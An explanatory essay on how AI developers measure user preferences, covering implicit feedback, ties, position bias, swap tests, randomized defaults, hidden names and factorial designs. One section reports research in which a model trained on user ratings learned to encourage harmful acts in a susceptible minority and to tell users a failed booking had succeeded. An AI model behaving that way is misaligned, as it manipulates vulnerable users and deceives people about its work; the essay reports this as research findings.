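AI developers can also look for feedback in what users write next, which requires no extra click. How much they find depends on what they count. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counted any message that praised the last answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing. It examined 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Nam and colleagues looked at emotional tone instead, and classed about 7% of developers' messages as negative and 1% as positive.

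Liu and colleagues would count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, though its tone is neutral. The user may be annoyed that the labels are missing, or may have thought of them only after seeing a good first plot. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints and corrections they extracted should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Training on the rest could teach an assistant to give vegan recipes to people who want meat.

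Silence is also hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found praise in only 1.25% of user messages and says that satisfied users often just end the conversation, but so do users who have given up. Copying an answer is ambiguous too, because the user may plan to use it or to ask another assistant what is wrong with it. Even praise can mislead, since Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with harmful requests.

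Finding feedback automatically is also hard. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The evidence on whether this feedback helps training is mixed. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without the complaint in its input, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved scores on a set of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on harder questions in all four.

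Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. In real conversations, a large model resolved 89% of complaints when given them and 70% when not, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. When only the response written with the complaint resolved it, an AI judge preferred that response 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

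An AI model also classified complaints as resolved or unresolved, and its classifications of real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was much better in a separate test with planted errors, where feedback also helped. So a complaint seems likely to help a model fix the answer in question, but it is less clear that it helps the model answer other people.

### Choices that the screen leaves out

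Some opinions are missing because users had no way to record them. If a voting screen has no "neither" button, a user who thinks both answers are bad must pick one or leave. If they pick, the developer learns which answer they thought was less bad, but not that they thought both were bad. The Bradley–Terry model can't recover that information, because it uses only the gaps between scores. Two assistants that are usually wrong can therefore get the same scores as two that are usually right.

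Developers often collect ties and then discard them. If 390 of 1,000 voters prefer A, 260 prefer B and 350 call a tie, A wins 60% of the votes when ties are excluded. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side lowers A's share to 56.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes only voters who had a preference. A developer deciding whether A is worth a higher price probably needs to know about the other 350.

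A tie also doesn't always mean that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes in which 30–40% were ties. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly when asked for the capital of France. Across individual votes, the difference between the models' ratings had little effect on the chance of a tie.

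By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that pairs of models with a smaller gap in votes had more ties (correlation −0.575). Both findings could be true, since averaging all the votes for a pair removes much of the variation between prompts. If so, dropping ties makes close contests look more decisive than they were.

Votes on slow responses can also be missing, because users may leave before the responses finish. Suppose a slow model wins 70% of votes on hard questions and 50% on easy ones, and users ask equal numbers of each. If everyone voted, it would win 60% overall. If 60% of the users with hard questions leave before voting, it wins only about 56%, because most of the remaining votes are on easy questions. Its score would then partly reflect its speed, though nobody intended that. Copilot Arena showed both responses at the same time, but doing so doesn't recover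 votes from users who left before the responses appeared.

### A few votes and uneven sampling

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, it was two. Both were losses by the second-placed version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have more influence than ordinary losses in the Bradley–Terry model, where a loss by an AI model with a predicted 95% chance of winning pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even contest.

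This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues chose the most influential votes to drop. Dropping two at random would almost never change the leader. The top two were versions of the same model, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference to a user. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes.

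Arena also decides which models people get to vote on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

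Bradley–Terry scores depend on how often a model wins against each opponent, so showing a model more often mainly makes its score more precise and doesn't by itself raise it. Scores become biased when models stop competing and the questions then change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but left early would get little credit for it. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the questions shifted from one type of task to another, and removing one model halfway changed the final ranking. They estimate that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

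Singh and colleagues also objected to companies testing many private versions and publishing only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Some of the advantage from this is luck. If ten equally good versions have scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena said that new votes after release remove this error, and estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It rejected a much larger figure from Singh and colleagues, saying it came from an arbitrary assumption in their simulation.

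Arena seems right that new votes correct for luck, provided it collects enough of them. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. But new votes don't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that is true only if its voters want what other users want. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

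### When training exploits a minority

A small group of users can also affect what an assistant learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sensible advice higher, but 2% rated encouragement higher. The model learned to encourage that 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

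Training can produce this result even when almost all ratings favour good behaviour, because the model can treat users differently. If the conversation contains clues about which users will reward encouragement, the model can get better ratings from them without getting worse ratings from everyone else. Unequal response rates could make the problem worse. If the susceptible 2% gave ratings ten times as often as other users, they would supply 17% of the ratings.

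The experiment used AI models to play the users, so it doesn't show how common such users are or how strongly real ratings would reward this behaviour. The descriptions of the susceptible users also made them fairly easy to recognise, by implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints, but the model still needed some difference between the groups to respond to.

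Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change when only 2% of users were susceptible. Filtering the training data with another AI model often reduced the harm, but not always. In a booking task, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The model trained on filtered data didn't do this, but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

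## Experiments that vary the interface

A company that controls the interface can learn things from experiments that it can't learn from its existing records. It keeps the responses the same, changes one feature of the display for a random half of users, and compares the two halves' choices. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in taste, patience and everything else, so any difference beyond chance comes from the display.

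### Identical pairs

The simplest experiment shows users two copies of the same response, so any departure from an even split comes from the display. Food researchers do the same with snacks and drinks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, used such "placebo" pairs to measure how much being asked for a preference pressures people to report one.

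The pressure to state a preference is strong. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), only about 30% of people given identical potato chips chose "no preference". Moving that option around the response sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share to as much as 60%. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019), which used identical grapefruit juices, "no preference" made up 24% of Americans' answers and 9% of Japanese participants' answers. Participants showed no clear tendency to favour the first juice, so people can report groundless preferences even when position has no clear effect on average.

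Showing each user several pairs of identical responses would help reveal individual habits that cancel out in the average. With five pairs, though, one in 16 people who choose at random will pick the same side every time.

Pairs of identical responses also provide a baseline for judging pairs of different ones. Suppose users shown identical responses choose the left 35% of the time, "equal" 30% and the right 35%. For two different responses, A and B, shown in random order, they choose A 45% of the time, "equal" 10% and B 45%. A and B win equally often, but users choose "equal" far less often than they do for identical responses. This suggests that some users prefer A and others prefer B, a split that win counts alone would not show. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) warn in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that one test based on this idea gives too many false alarms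 unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. With 200 identical pairs, for example, the 30% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

Users may treat identical responses as a bug and click anything, so the result may not apply to ordinary pairs. A less conspicuous test shows two different drafts from the same model in random order. Each draft is equally likely to appear on either side, so if position has no effect, users should choose each side equally often on average. The same is true of any pair shown in random order, so developers can measure the average position effect without identical pairs. They do need identical pairs to find out how people behave when there is nothing to choose between.

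### The swap test

A swap test shows the same pair of responses in both orders. If each user sees only one order, the developer can separate the average position effect from the quality gap, but can't tell which users would have chosen differently in the other order. To identify those users, the developer has to show each user both orders.

Suppose 1,000 users each see a pair twice, the second time with the sides swapped.

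| Choices | Users |
|---|---|
| A both times | 400 |
| B both times | 250 |
| The first response both times | 230 |
| The second response both times | 120 |

The last two rows contain 350 users whose choice of response changed, but position may not have caused all of these changes. If users only made independent random errors, the two rows would be equal on average. The evidence for a position effect is that the third row has 110 more users than the fourth. This excess matches the difference in A's share, which is 63% when A comes first and 52% when it comes second.

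The number of reversals alone doesn't show whether either position has an advantage, or which one. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an AI model on two sets of comparisons from political science. Swapping the order of the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set and 8.5% in the other. In the first set, the model tended to favor whichever statement came second, but in the other set it had almost no preference for either position on average. Repeating 493 requests unchanged gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so random error explains only a small part of the reversals.

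A swap test can also show how much position has diluted a preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written itself in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where swapping the order made no difference. Position had decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and 26% of the other comparisons, so the raw percentages understated this preference much more than the other preferences.

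### Asking again after a delay

People make far more random errors than this, so a swap test with people needs a comparison group that sees the same order twice. The user in the earlier example chooses A 69% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If their random errors are independent between displays, they will change their choice 54% of the time when the second display swaps the order and 45% of the time when it keeps the same order. A developer who ran only the swapped version might blame the layout for reversals that mostly come from random error.

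The developer should choose at random which pairs of responses to show a user again and whether to swap their positions. A user who sees a pair again after a minute may remember their first choice and repeat it to look consistent, while after a month their needs may have changed. Randomizing the delay can show whether users reverse their choices more often after longer delays, although it can't separate fading memory from changing preferences.

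Results also depend on what annotators are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated similarity on a five-point scale, and their repeated ratings never moved by more than one point. Similarity is symmetric, so the order of the responses should matter less here than when annotators are asked which response is better.

Repeated choices can also help researchers decide which votes to keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten people to choose again three days later. Their slight preferences were too inconsistent, so it tested AI models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the test less noisy but excludes the close pairs, where layout can affect the result most. Repeating a pair in the same order also can't reveal a habit of choosing the first response.

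### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

A response's position does little harm when it only breaks a tie, but does more when it overrides a preference. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) proposes a way to tell these cases apart, using data from language models, whose randomness researchers can control with a setting called temperature.

| Classification | Choices with almost no randomness | Choices with more randomness, over both orders |
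|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | Position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | Position decides | Each option wins half the time |

Randomness can reveal a preference that position hides. Suppose a model values A at 5 and B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so each option wins in one of the two orders and the model looks indifferent. With a uniform random error of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first, while A wins only 62.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time.

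Yin and colleagues asked three models to choose between wall colours for a child's room. With almost no randomness, position decided at least 98% of choices in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. With more randomness and 50 trials in each order, eight of the 12 combinations showed a significant preference for one colour, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. So in most of the 12, position had been overriding a preference.

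The method also works with people, who already choose with some randomness. Researchers can show the two responses in each order equally often and test whether one is chosen more than half the time. Collecting enough choices from each person is difficult. Researchers need about 125 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 62.5% share from an even split, and a person asked the same question that many times would remember it.

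Pooling many users provides enough votes but makes the result harder to interpret. In the example where A wins 69% of votes from the first position and 40% from the second, the first response wins in either order, but A is ahead overall with 55%. Every user might slightly prefer A, with position often overriding that preference. But the totals would be the same if 40% of users always chose A, 31% always chose B, and 29% saw no difference and took the first response, in which case position would never override anyone's preference.

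### Adding an "equal" option

Giving a random half of users an "equal" button can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose 30% of users see no difference, and 80% of them take the first response when they have to choose, while everyone else splits evenly. Without the button, the first response gets 35% + 24% = 59% of the votes. If everyone who sees no difference presses the button, the remaining votes split evenly. If the first response still leads among those votes, position may be overriding preferences. But it could also lead because many people who can't tell the options apart still avoid the button, as the snack and juice tests suggest.

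People also disagree about how much better one answer must be to count as the winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other named a winner. When both named a winner, they usually agreed on which. If one group of users reports more ties than another, the groups may therefore differ in how readily they call a tie.

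The design also assumes that the button doesn't affect users who never press it. That assumption can fail for AI judges, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. In one layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the new "equal" option in only one of 1,200 swapped pairs, yet its verdict depended on the order in 69.8% of pairs, up from 53.2%.

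Giving GPT-5-mini the option to call a tie reduced outright reversals, in which swapping the order of the responses changed the winner, from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%. But in another 26.4% of pairs, the model called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, so its verdict depended on the order more often than it did without the option. A developer should count both kinds of change. Zarei and colleagues had no human judgments, so their results don't show how often people would behave this way.

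### Randomized defaults

To measure the effect of a default, a company can randomly assign some users model A as the default and others model B, and let both groups switch. The difference in A's share between the groups is the default effect. A third group sees a screen that requires them to choose a model before their first message. This group's selections show what users choose when they have to pay attention, although some may click the first or most familiar name to get past the screen.

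Users in the active-choice group may never have tried either model, and the same lack of experience was the main limitation of choice screens in the search-engine experiment. A company should also keep measuring for some time, because results after one week can overstate how much of the effect lasts. In that experiment, Bing's share among people who accepted money to make it their default for two days was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months, as Allcott and colleagues report.

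The company should compare everyone it assigned to each default, including people who switched immediately or stopped using the product. If it left out the people who switched, both remaining groups would seem content with their default.

### The consistent-chooser method

Randomizing the default can also show what some users prefer, even though each user sees only one default. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer these preferences from people who choose against the default.

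Suppose 85% of users choose response A when A is the default, and 40% choose it when B is the default. The 40% switched to A, so they would presumably have kept it if it had been the default. Similarly, the 15% who switched from A to B would presumably have kept B. The remaining 45% choose whichever response is the default.

| Users | When A is the default | When B is the default | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
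| Always choose A | A | A | 40% |
| Always choose B | B | B | 15% |
| Follow the default | A | B | 45% |

Among users who choose the same option under either default, 40/(40 + 15), or 73%, choose A. The share of all users who prefer A lies between 40%, if none of those who follow the default prefer it, and 85%, if all of them do. A company that tested only A as the default would have reported that 85% of users prefer A, and one that tested only B as the default would have reported that most users prefer B.

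The method depends on four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change what users prefer. This fails if they come to like whichever model they start with.
2. The company assigns defaults at random, or in some other way that is unrelated to what users would choose.
3. Users who choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it. If a misleading name like "Pro" draws people to A in both groups, the method counts them as preferring A.
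4. Nobody moves against the default, choosing A only when B is the default and B only when A is.

The fourth assumption could fail if some users distrust the company and reject whatever default it sets. Suppose 5% do. The true shares would be 35% who always choose A, 10% who always choose B, 50% who follow the default and 5% who reject it. A's share among consistent users would be 35/45, or 78%. The method misclassifies half of those who reject the default as always choosing A and half as always choosing B, which moves the estimate closer to an even split. Without the fourth assumption, the data would show only that at least 25% of all users prefer A.

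Extending the 73% to people who follow the default requires evidence, because they may differ from everyone else. Experienced users may be more likely both to change settings and to want A. Or people may follow the default when they care little about the choice. If A is a slow reasoning model that a few users badly need and B is a fast one that others mildly prefer, the people who make the effort to switch will disproportionately want A.

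Goldin and Reck apply the method to a company pension plan in the United States. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. The method implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7% of those preferred to join. Demographic groups with more consistent employees also had a stronger preference for joining, which suggests that those who followed the default were less keen to join. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, the estimated share who preferred to join was 70.9% among those who followed the default and 75.0% overall. If the remaining differences in consistency came from how much employees cared about the choice, the figures would be 56.1% and 69.2%. Most employees preferred to join under either estimate, but the size of the majority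 depends on assumptions that the enrolment records can't test.

A company can learn more about the followers by also randomizing how easy it is to switch. Suppose a prominent one-click button changes A's share to 70% when A is the default and 45% when B is. Then 45% of users always choose A, 30% always choose B, and 25% follow the default. The button has turned 20% of users from followers into consistent choosers, with 5% preferring A and 15% preferring B. Only a quarter of these users prefer A, so applying the original 73% to all followers would have overestimated how many prefer A. This assumes that the button makes it easier for users to act on a preference without changing the preference.

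The active-choice group offers another way to estimate what followers want. If 60% of that group choose A, and their choices reflect their preferences, then subtracting the 40% who always choose A leaves 20% who are followers and prefer A. So 20 of every 45 followers, or 44%, prefer A.

### Hidden and changed names

A developer can measure how much a company's reputation affects users' choices by showing the models' names to a random half of users, hiding them from the rest, and comparing the results for the same responses. Researchers can also separate the effect of the name from that of the text by putting false names on some texts. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose an AI-written passage over a human-written one 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. Two replications with differently worded labels found a bias of similar size. A company would have to deceive its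 customers to use false labels, so showing and hiding the true names is usually better.

Readers can miss a label, which makes its effect look smaller, but it is still safer to include them in the comparison. People who notice one label may differ from those who notice another, so groups limited to people who noticed their label are no longer strictly random. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged material with different source labels. Among the 415 who correctly identified their label, average evaluations were 3.90 for a human source, 3.14 for AI and 3.02 without a label.

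Hiding a model's name doesn't always conceal which model wrote an answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions, both with the models' names hidden and with them shown. Showing the names made the judges slightly less likely to favour their own model's answers, so the names weren't the main cause of that favouritism. A person who uses ChatGPT every day might likewise recognise its style, or prefer it because they are used to it.

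Users can come to associate even a neutral label with good or bad responses. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants compared texts from four hidden models in three contexts, with the texts shown in random order each time. But "Model A" was always the same model for a given participant, so someone who liked its first text might have expected to like the next. Using new labels for each comparison would prevent this.

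Changing a label can also affect what people say without affecting what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners above a flattering chatbot, or no banner. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so measuring only perceptions would have made the warnings seem effective.

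### Varying length, tone and format together

Style control can fail to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its completeness. A factorial design avoids this by randomizing several features at once. With two lengths, two tones and two formats, each response has eight versions. The developer chooses among them at random, so long responses are no more likely than short ones to be friendly or have headings.

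*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) used this approach to test whether AI search engines favour well-known brands for their names or for how their pages are written. The researchers kept the competing pages fixed and separately changed the brand name and the writing style on one page. An audit of ordinary search results couldn't have separated the two effects, because real brands differ in both their names and their pages.

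Every vote in a factorial experiment helps estimate every feature's effect. If measuring the average effect of one feature takes 3,000 votes, the same 3,000 can measure all three about as precisely. The design can also show whether one feature changes the effect of another. Zarei and colleagues tested all four combinations of two changes to the instructions for AI judges. For one layout, they measured how often GPT-5-mini's verdict depended on the order.

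| | Judge immediately | Write an analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick a winner | 49.9% | 34.5% |
| May answer "equal" | 52.8% | 27.8% |

The "equal" option made the judge slightly less consistent when it answered immediately, but more consistent when it wrote an analysis first. Testing the option without the analysis would have suggested dropping it. Interactions like this take more data to detect. Finding a five-point difference in the effect of headings between long and short responses takes about four times as many votes as finding a five-point average effect.

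Formatting is the easiest feature to vary on its own, because software can add or remove bold text and bullet points without changing a word. Changing the tone requires some rewriting, and length is even harder to isolate. Adding useful detail changes the content, while stating the same facts in more words tests whether people like padding. A developer who wants to measure both effects would need to vary detail and padding separately.

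Researchers also need to check the rewrites. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a set length, first drafts came within 10% of the target between 7% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, so a program counted the words and sent back drafts that missed. Once the lengths matched, the longer summary's share of wins with AI judges fell from about 74% to 57%, though the revisions may also have changed the content.

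### A test that a product team could run

Suppose a team wants to compare a new model with its current one, and to find out how much position affects the result. It could run the following experiment:

1. Finish generating both responses before showing either, then show them at the same time without names.
2. Choose at random which response comes first. Save the order for every display, including those where the user doesn't vote.
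3. Give a random half of users an "equal" button.
4. Use two copies of the same response in one display out of ten.
5. A week later, show some randomly chosen users their pair again, half of them in the same order and half with the order swapped.

The team should decide in advance how small a position effect it needs to detect. A five-point effect means that a response's chance of winning is five points higher when it comes first, for example 52.5% instead of 47.5%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are these two chances, the number of votes needed in each order is:

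(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when position has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.499/0.0025, or about 1,565 votes in each order and 3,130 in total. If the team instead meant that the first response's share rises from 50% to 55%, the gap between the two orders would be ten points, and about 780 votes in total would be enough.

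Only votes for a winner in a real pair count toward the 3,130. If half of users have the tie button and 30% of those press it, 15% of votes will be ties. If 10% of users vote and 90% of displays contain real pairs, the team needs 3,130/(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.85), or about 41,000 displays. That would also produce about 410 votes on identical pairs, enough to detect a strong position effect but not one of five points.

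The calculation assumes one vote per user. Five votes from someone who always picks the response on the left contain less information than votes from five different people. If each user votes five times and the correlation between a user's votes for the first position is 0.1, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many votes, or about 4,380 from 876 users. The team should also fix the number of votes before starting, because checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one would raise the false alarm rate well above 5%.

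If the first response wins 51% of the 3,130 votes, the estimated position effect is two points (51% minus 49%), plus or minus 3.5 points. That result wouldn't show that position matters, but it wouldn't rule out a five-point effect either. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many votes.

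## Experiments that compare choices with an independent standard

A user may choose the same response in either order, with or without an "equal" button, and still be making a mistake. Suppose an assistant confidently recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. A user who treats confidence as proof will choose that response in every layout. Similarly, a user who gives in to a wish for praise may choose the flattering response wherever it appears. Researchers can't detect either problem by varying the display, because the display doesn't cause it. They need to compare the choice with a standard they obtain separately, such as a correct answer or what the same person wanted before using the assistant.

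### Assigned values

The standard is clearest when researchers create it themselves. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) explained the theory behind assigned-value experiments, which pay participants by a known rule. For example, a researcher might promise a buyer $3 for the first token they buy and $2 for the second. The tokens are otherwise worthless, so a buyer who pays $2.50 for the second has made a mistake, whatever their tastes.

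The method assumes that people take more money over less when doing so has no drawback. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, notes that this assumption can fail if participants find the task tiring, enjoy it as a game, or care what other people earn. Experimenters therefore usually pay a small commission on each trade, to make trading worth the effort, and tell participants only about their own rewards.

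A researcher could use the same method to test whether an assistant's tone misleads people. Suppose an assistant describes two phone plans, costing $6 and $7, and each participant earns $10 minus the cost of the plan they pick. If 95% pick the cheaper plan when both descriptions sound equally confident, but only 80% do when the more expensive plan's description sounds more confident, the difference in tone has cost about 15 in 100 participants a dollar each.

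The payment has to be large enough to justify the effort. If two minutes of careful reading raises someone's chance of earning an extra dollar by ten percentage points, the reading earns ten cents on average, or $3 an hour. A participant may sensibly skip it.

The main weakness is that participants pursue an assigned goal instead of their own. Someone paid to find the cheaper plan will ignore a friendly tone that they might value at home. Smith responds to complaints about realism by arguing that an experiment only has to distinguish between competing theories, and that researchers should use field tests to check whether the result holds elsewhere. The phone-plan experiment could show that confidence can lead people away from a goal, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

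### A delivery game with known scores

Researchers can misread people's choices even when they know what each outcome is worth. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid. Most moves cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Participants then picked the path they preferred from each pair of short paths.

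The usual training formula assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a path by its *regret*, meaning how much worse off it leaves the driver than the best possible driving would have:

Regret = best result possible from the start − (total on the path + best result possible from the end)

In a simplified version, every move costs $1, arriving pays $50, and the van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible result is $44. One path goes two moves towards the destination and another goes two moves away from it, so both have a total of −$2. From the end of the first path, the best remaining result is $46, so the regret is $44 − (−$2 + $46) = $0. From the end of the second, it is $42, so the regret is $4. Most people would surely prefer the first path, but a formula based on totals predicts an even split.

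Regret predicted the participants' 1,812 choices slightly better than totals did. On average, it gave a probability of roughly 57% to the choice a participant made, compared with 54% for totals and 50% for guessing. Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

These results come from 50 of the 143 participants. Knox and colleagues removed 58 for poor answers to a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a path that hit a sheep. They could call that preference a mistake only because they had set the scores, whereas a developer with ordinary chat votes has no such scores to identify confused voters. But the dollar values were pretend, since everyone received a flat $5. By Smith's standard this was role-playing, so some of the 35 may have understood the game and preferred that path because they found hitting the sheep funny.

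The distinction could matter for long conversations with an assistant. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may lead to a better answer, just as a move towards the destination costs money now. A user who judges each message by its immediate value would give the question a lower rating. A developer who didn't know whether users were judging immediate value or the eventual result could mistake one for the other.

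### Better measurement or a supplied answer

If people don't choose the way a formula assumes, a developer can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They pushed some participants towards judging by totals and others by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

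| Change | People per group | Effect when the target was totals | Effect when the target was regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Too small to distinguish from chance |

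The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying values. This is plausible for the game, because everyone learned the same scores. Someone asked which path they "prefer" has to decide whether to judge the result or the driving, and a clearer question removes that ambiguity. Showing numbers on the screen is harder to defend as a way to measure preferences, because a participant could pick the better number without looking at the paths.

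Because the true scores were known, the researchers could run a better test than checking whether people's choices fit the formula. They trained simulated vans on the choices and measured how well the vans drove by the true scores. In most comparisons, vans trained on the altered choices drove near-perfectly more often than vans trained on the control group's choices. The exception was teaching people to calculate totals, which made their choices fit the formula better but led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to a known flaw in totals. If two paths have the same number of moves, comparing their totals can't show whether each move costs $1 or earns $1, and a van trained on the wrong answer may never go to the destination.

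A reward model that predicts labelers' choices more accurately doesn't necessarily measure their preferences better. If a company taught labelers always to pick the longer response, its reward model would predict their choices almost perfectly while learning nothing about what they want. To discover this, the company would need known scores or some other standard.

It may be impossible to avoid influencing people's answers completely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their judgments because they believed their answers would shape an AI system. Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up made them judge more by the quality of the decision.

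### Responses with a correct answer

Researchers can also test whether people choose a correct response over an incorrect one, as in the earlier study that planted bad lines of code among the suggestions students saw. People's choices in such tests depend on whether they recognise the error and whether they care about it. Paying some participants for accuracy helps researchers tell these two factors apart.

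Suppose 55% of people choose the correct response when the incorrect one sounds more confident. A researcher then offers a random half of them $1 for choosing correctly. If that group's accuracy rises to 80%, many people could have found the error but didn't think it was worth the trouble. If it stays at 55%, they probably couldn't find the error, though $1 may also have been too little to make them try. Developers would need to give sources or warnings to users who can't find errors, but users who can and don't bother may need only a reason to check.

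Correctness works best as a standard for facts and calculations. A correct answer can still be unhelpful, so a user may reasonably prefer a clear explanation with a trivial error to a flawless one they can't follow. Many requests, such as for advice on whether to change careers, have no correct answer. Payment also makes people check more carefully than usual, so the unpaid 55% is closer to their usual behavior than the 80%, which shows what they are capable of.

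### What people said beforehand

When there is no correct answer, researchers can ask people what they want before showing them any responses. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM's survey of 1,500 people. Participants rated the importance of each quality on sliders that didn't show numbers, and described in their own words how an AI model should behave.

Participants then each held about six conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They also gave their reasons for choosing their favourite and rated how well it had done on seven of the same qualities. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, to stop length from swaying the ratings.

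Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the priorities people reported in a survey with 29,347 ratings. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to answers from models that other participants considered strong on it. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on text measures meant to capture that quality. Features the survey didn't cover, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly linked to ratings as those measures.

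People may not know what drives their ratings, or the text measures may not capture what people mean by "factual" or "creative". The link with other participants' opinions suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. People may also want different things in different conversations, and some rated even identical answers inconsistently.

More specific statements were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, but participants' general priorities didn't predict how they felt about length. Asking specifically about length would therefore give researchers a better standard for judging choices about it.

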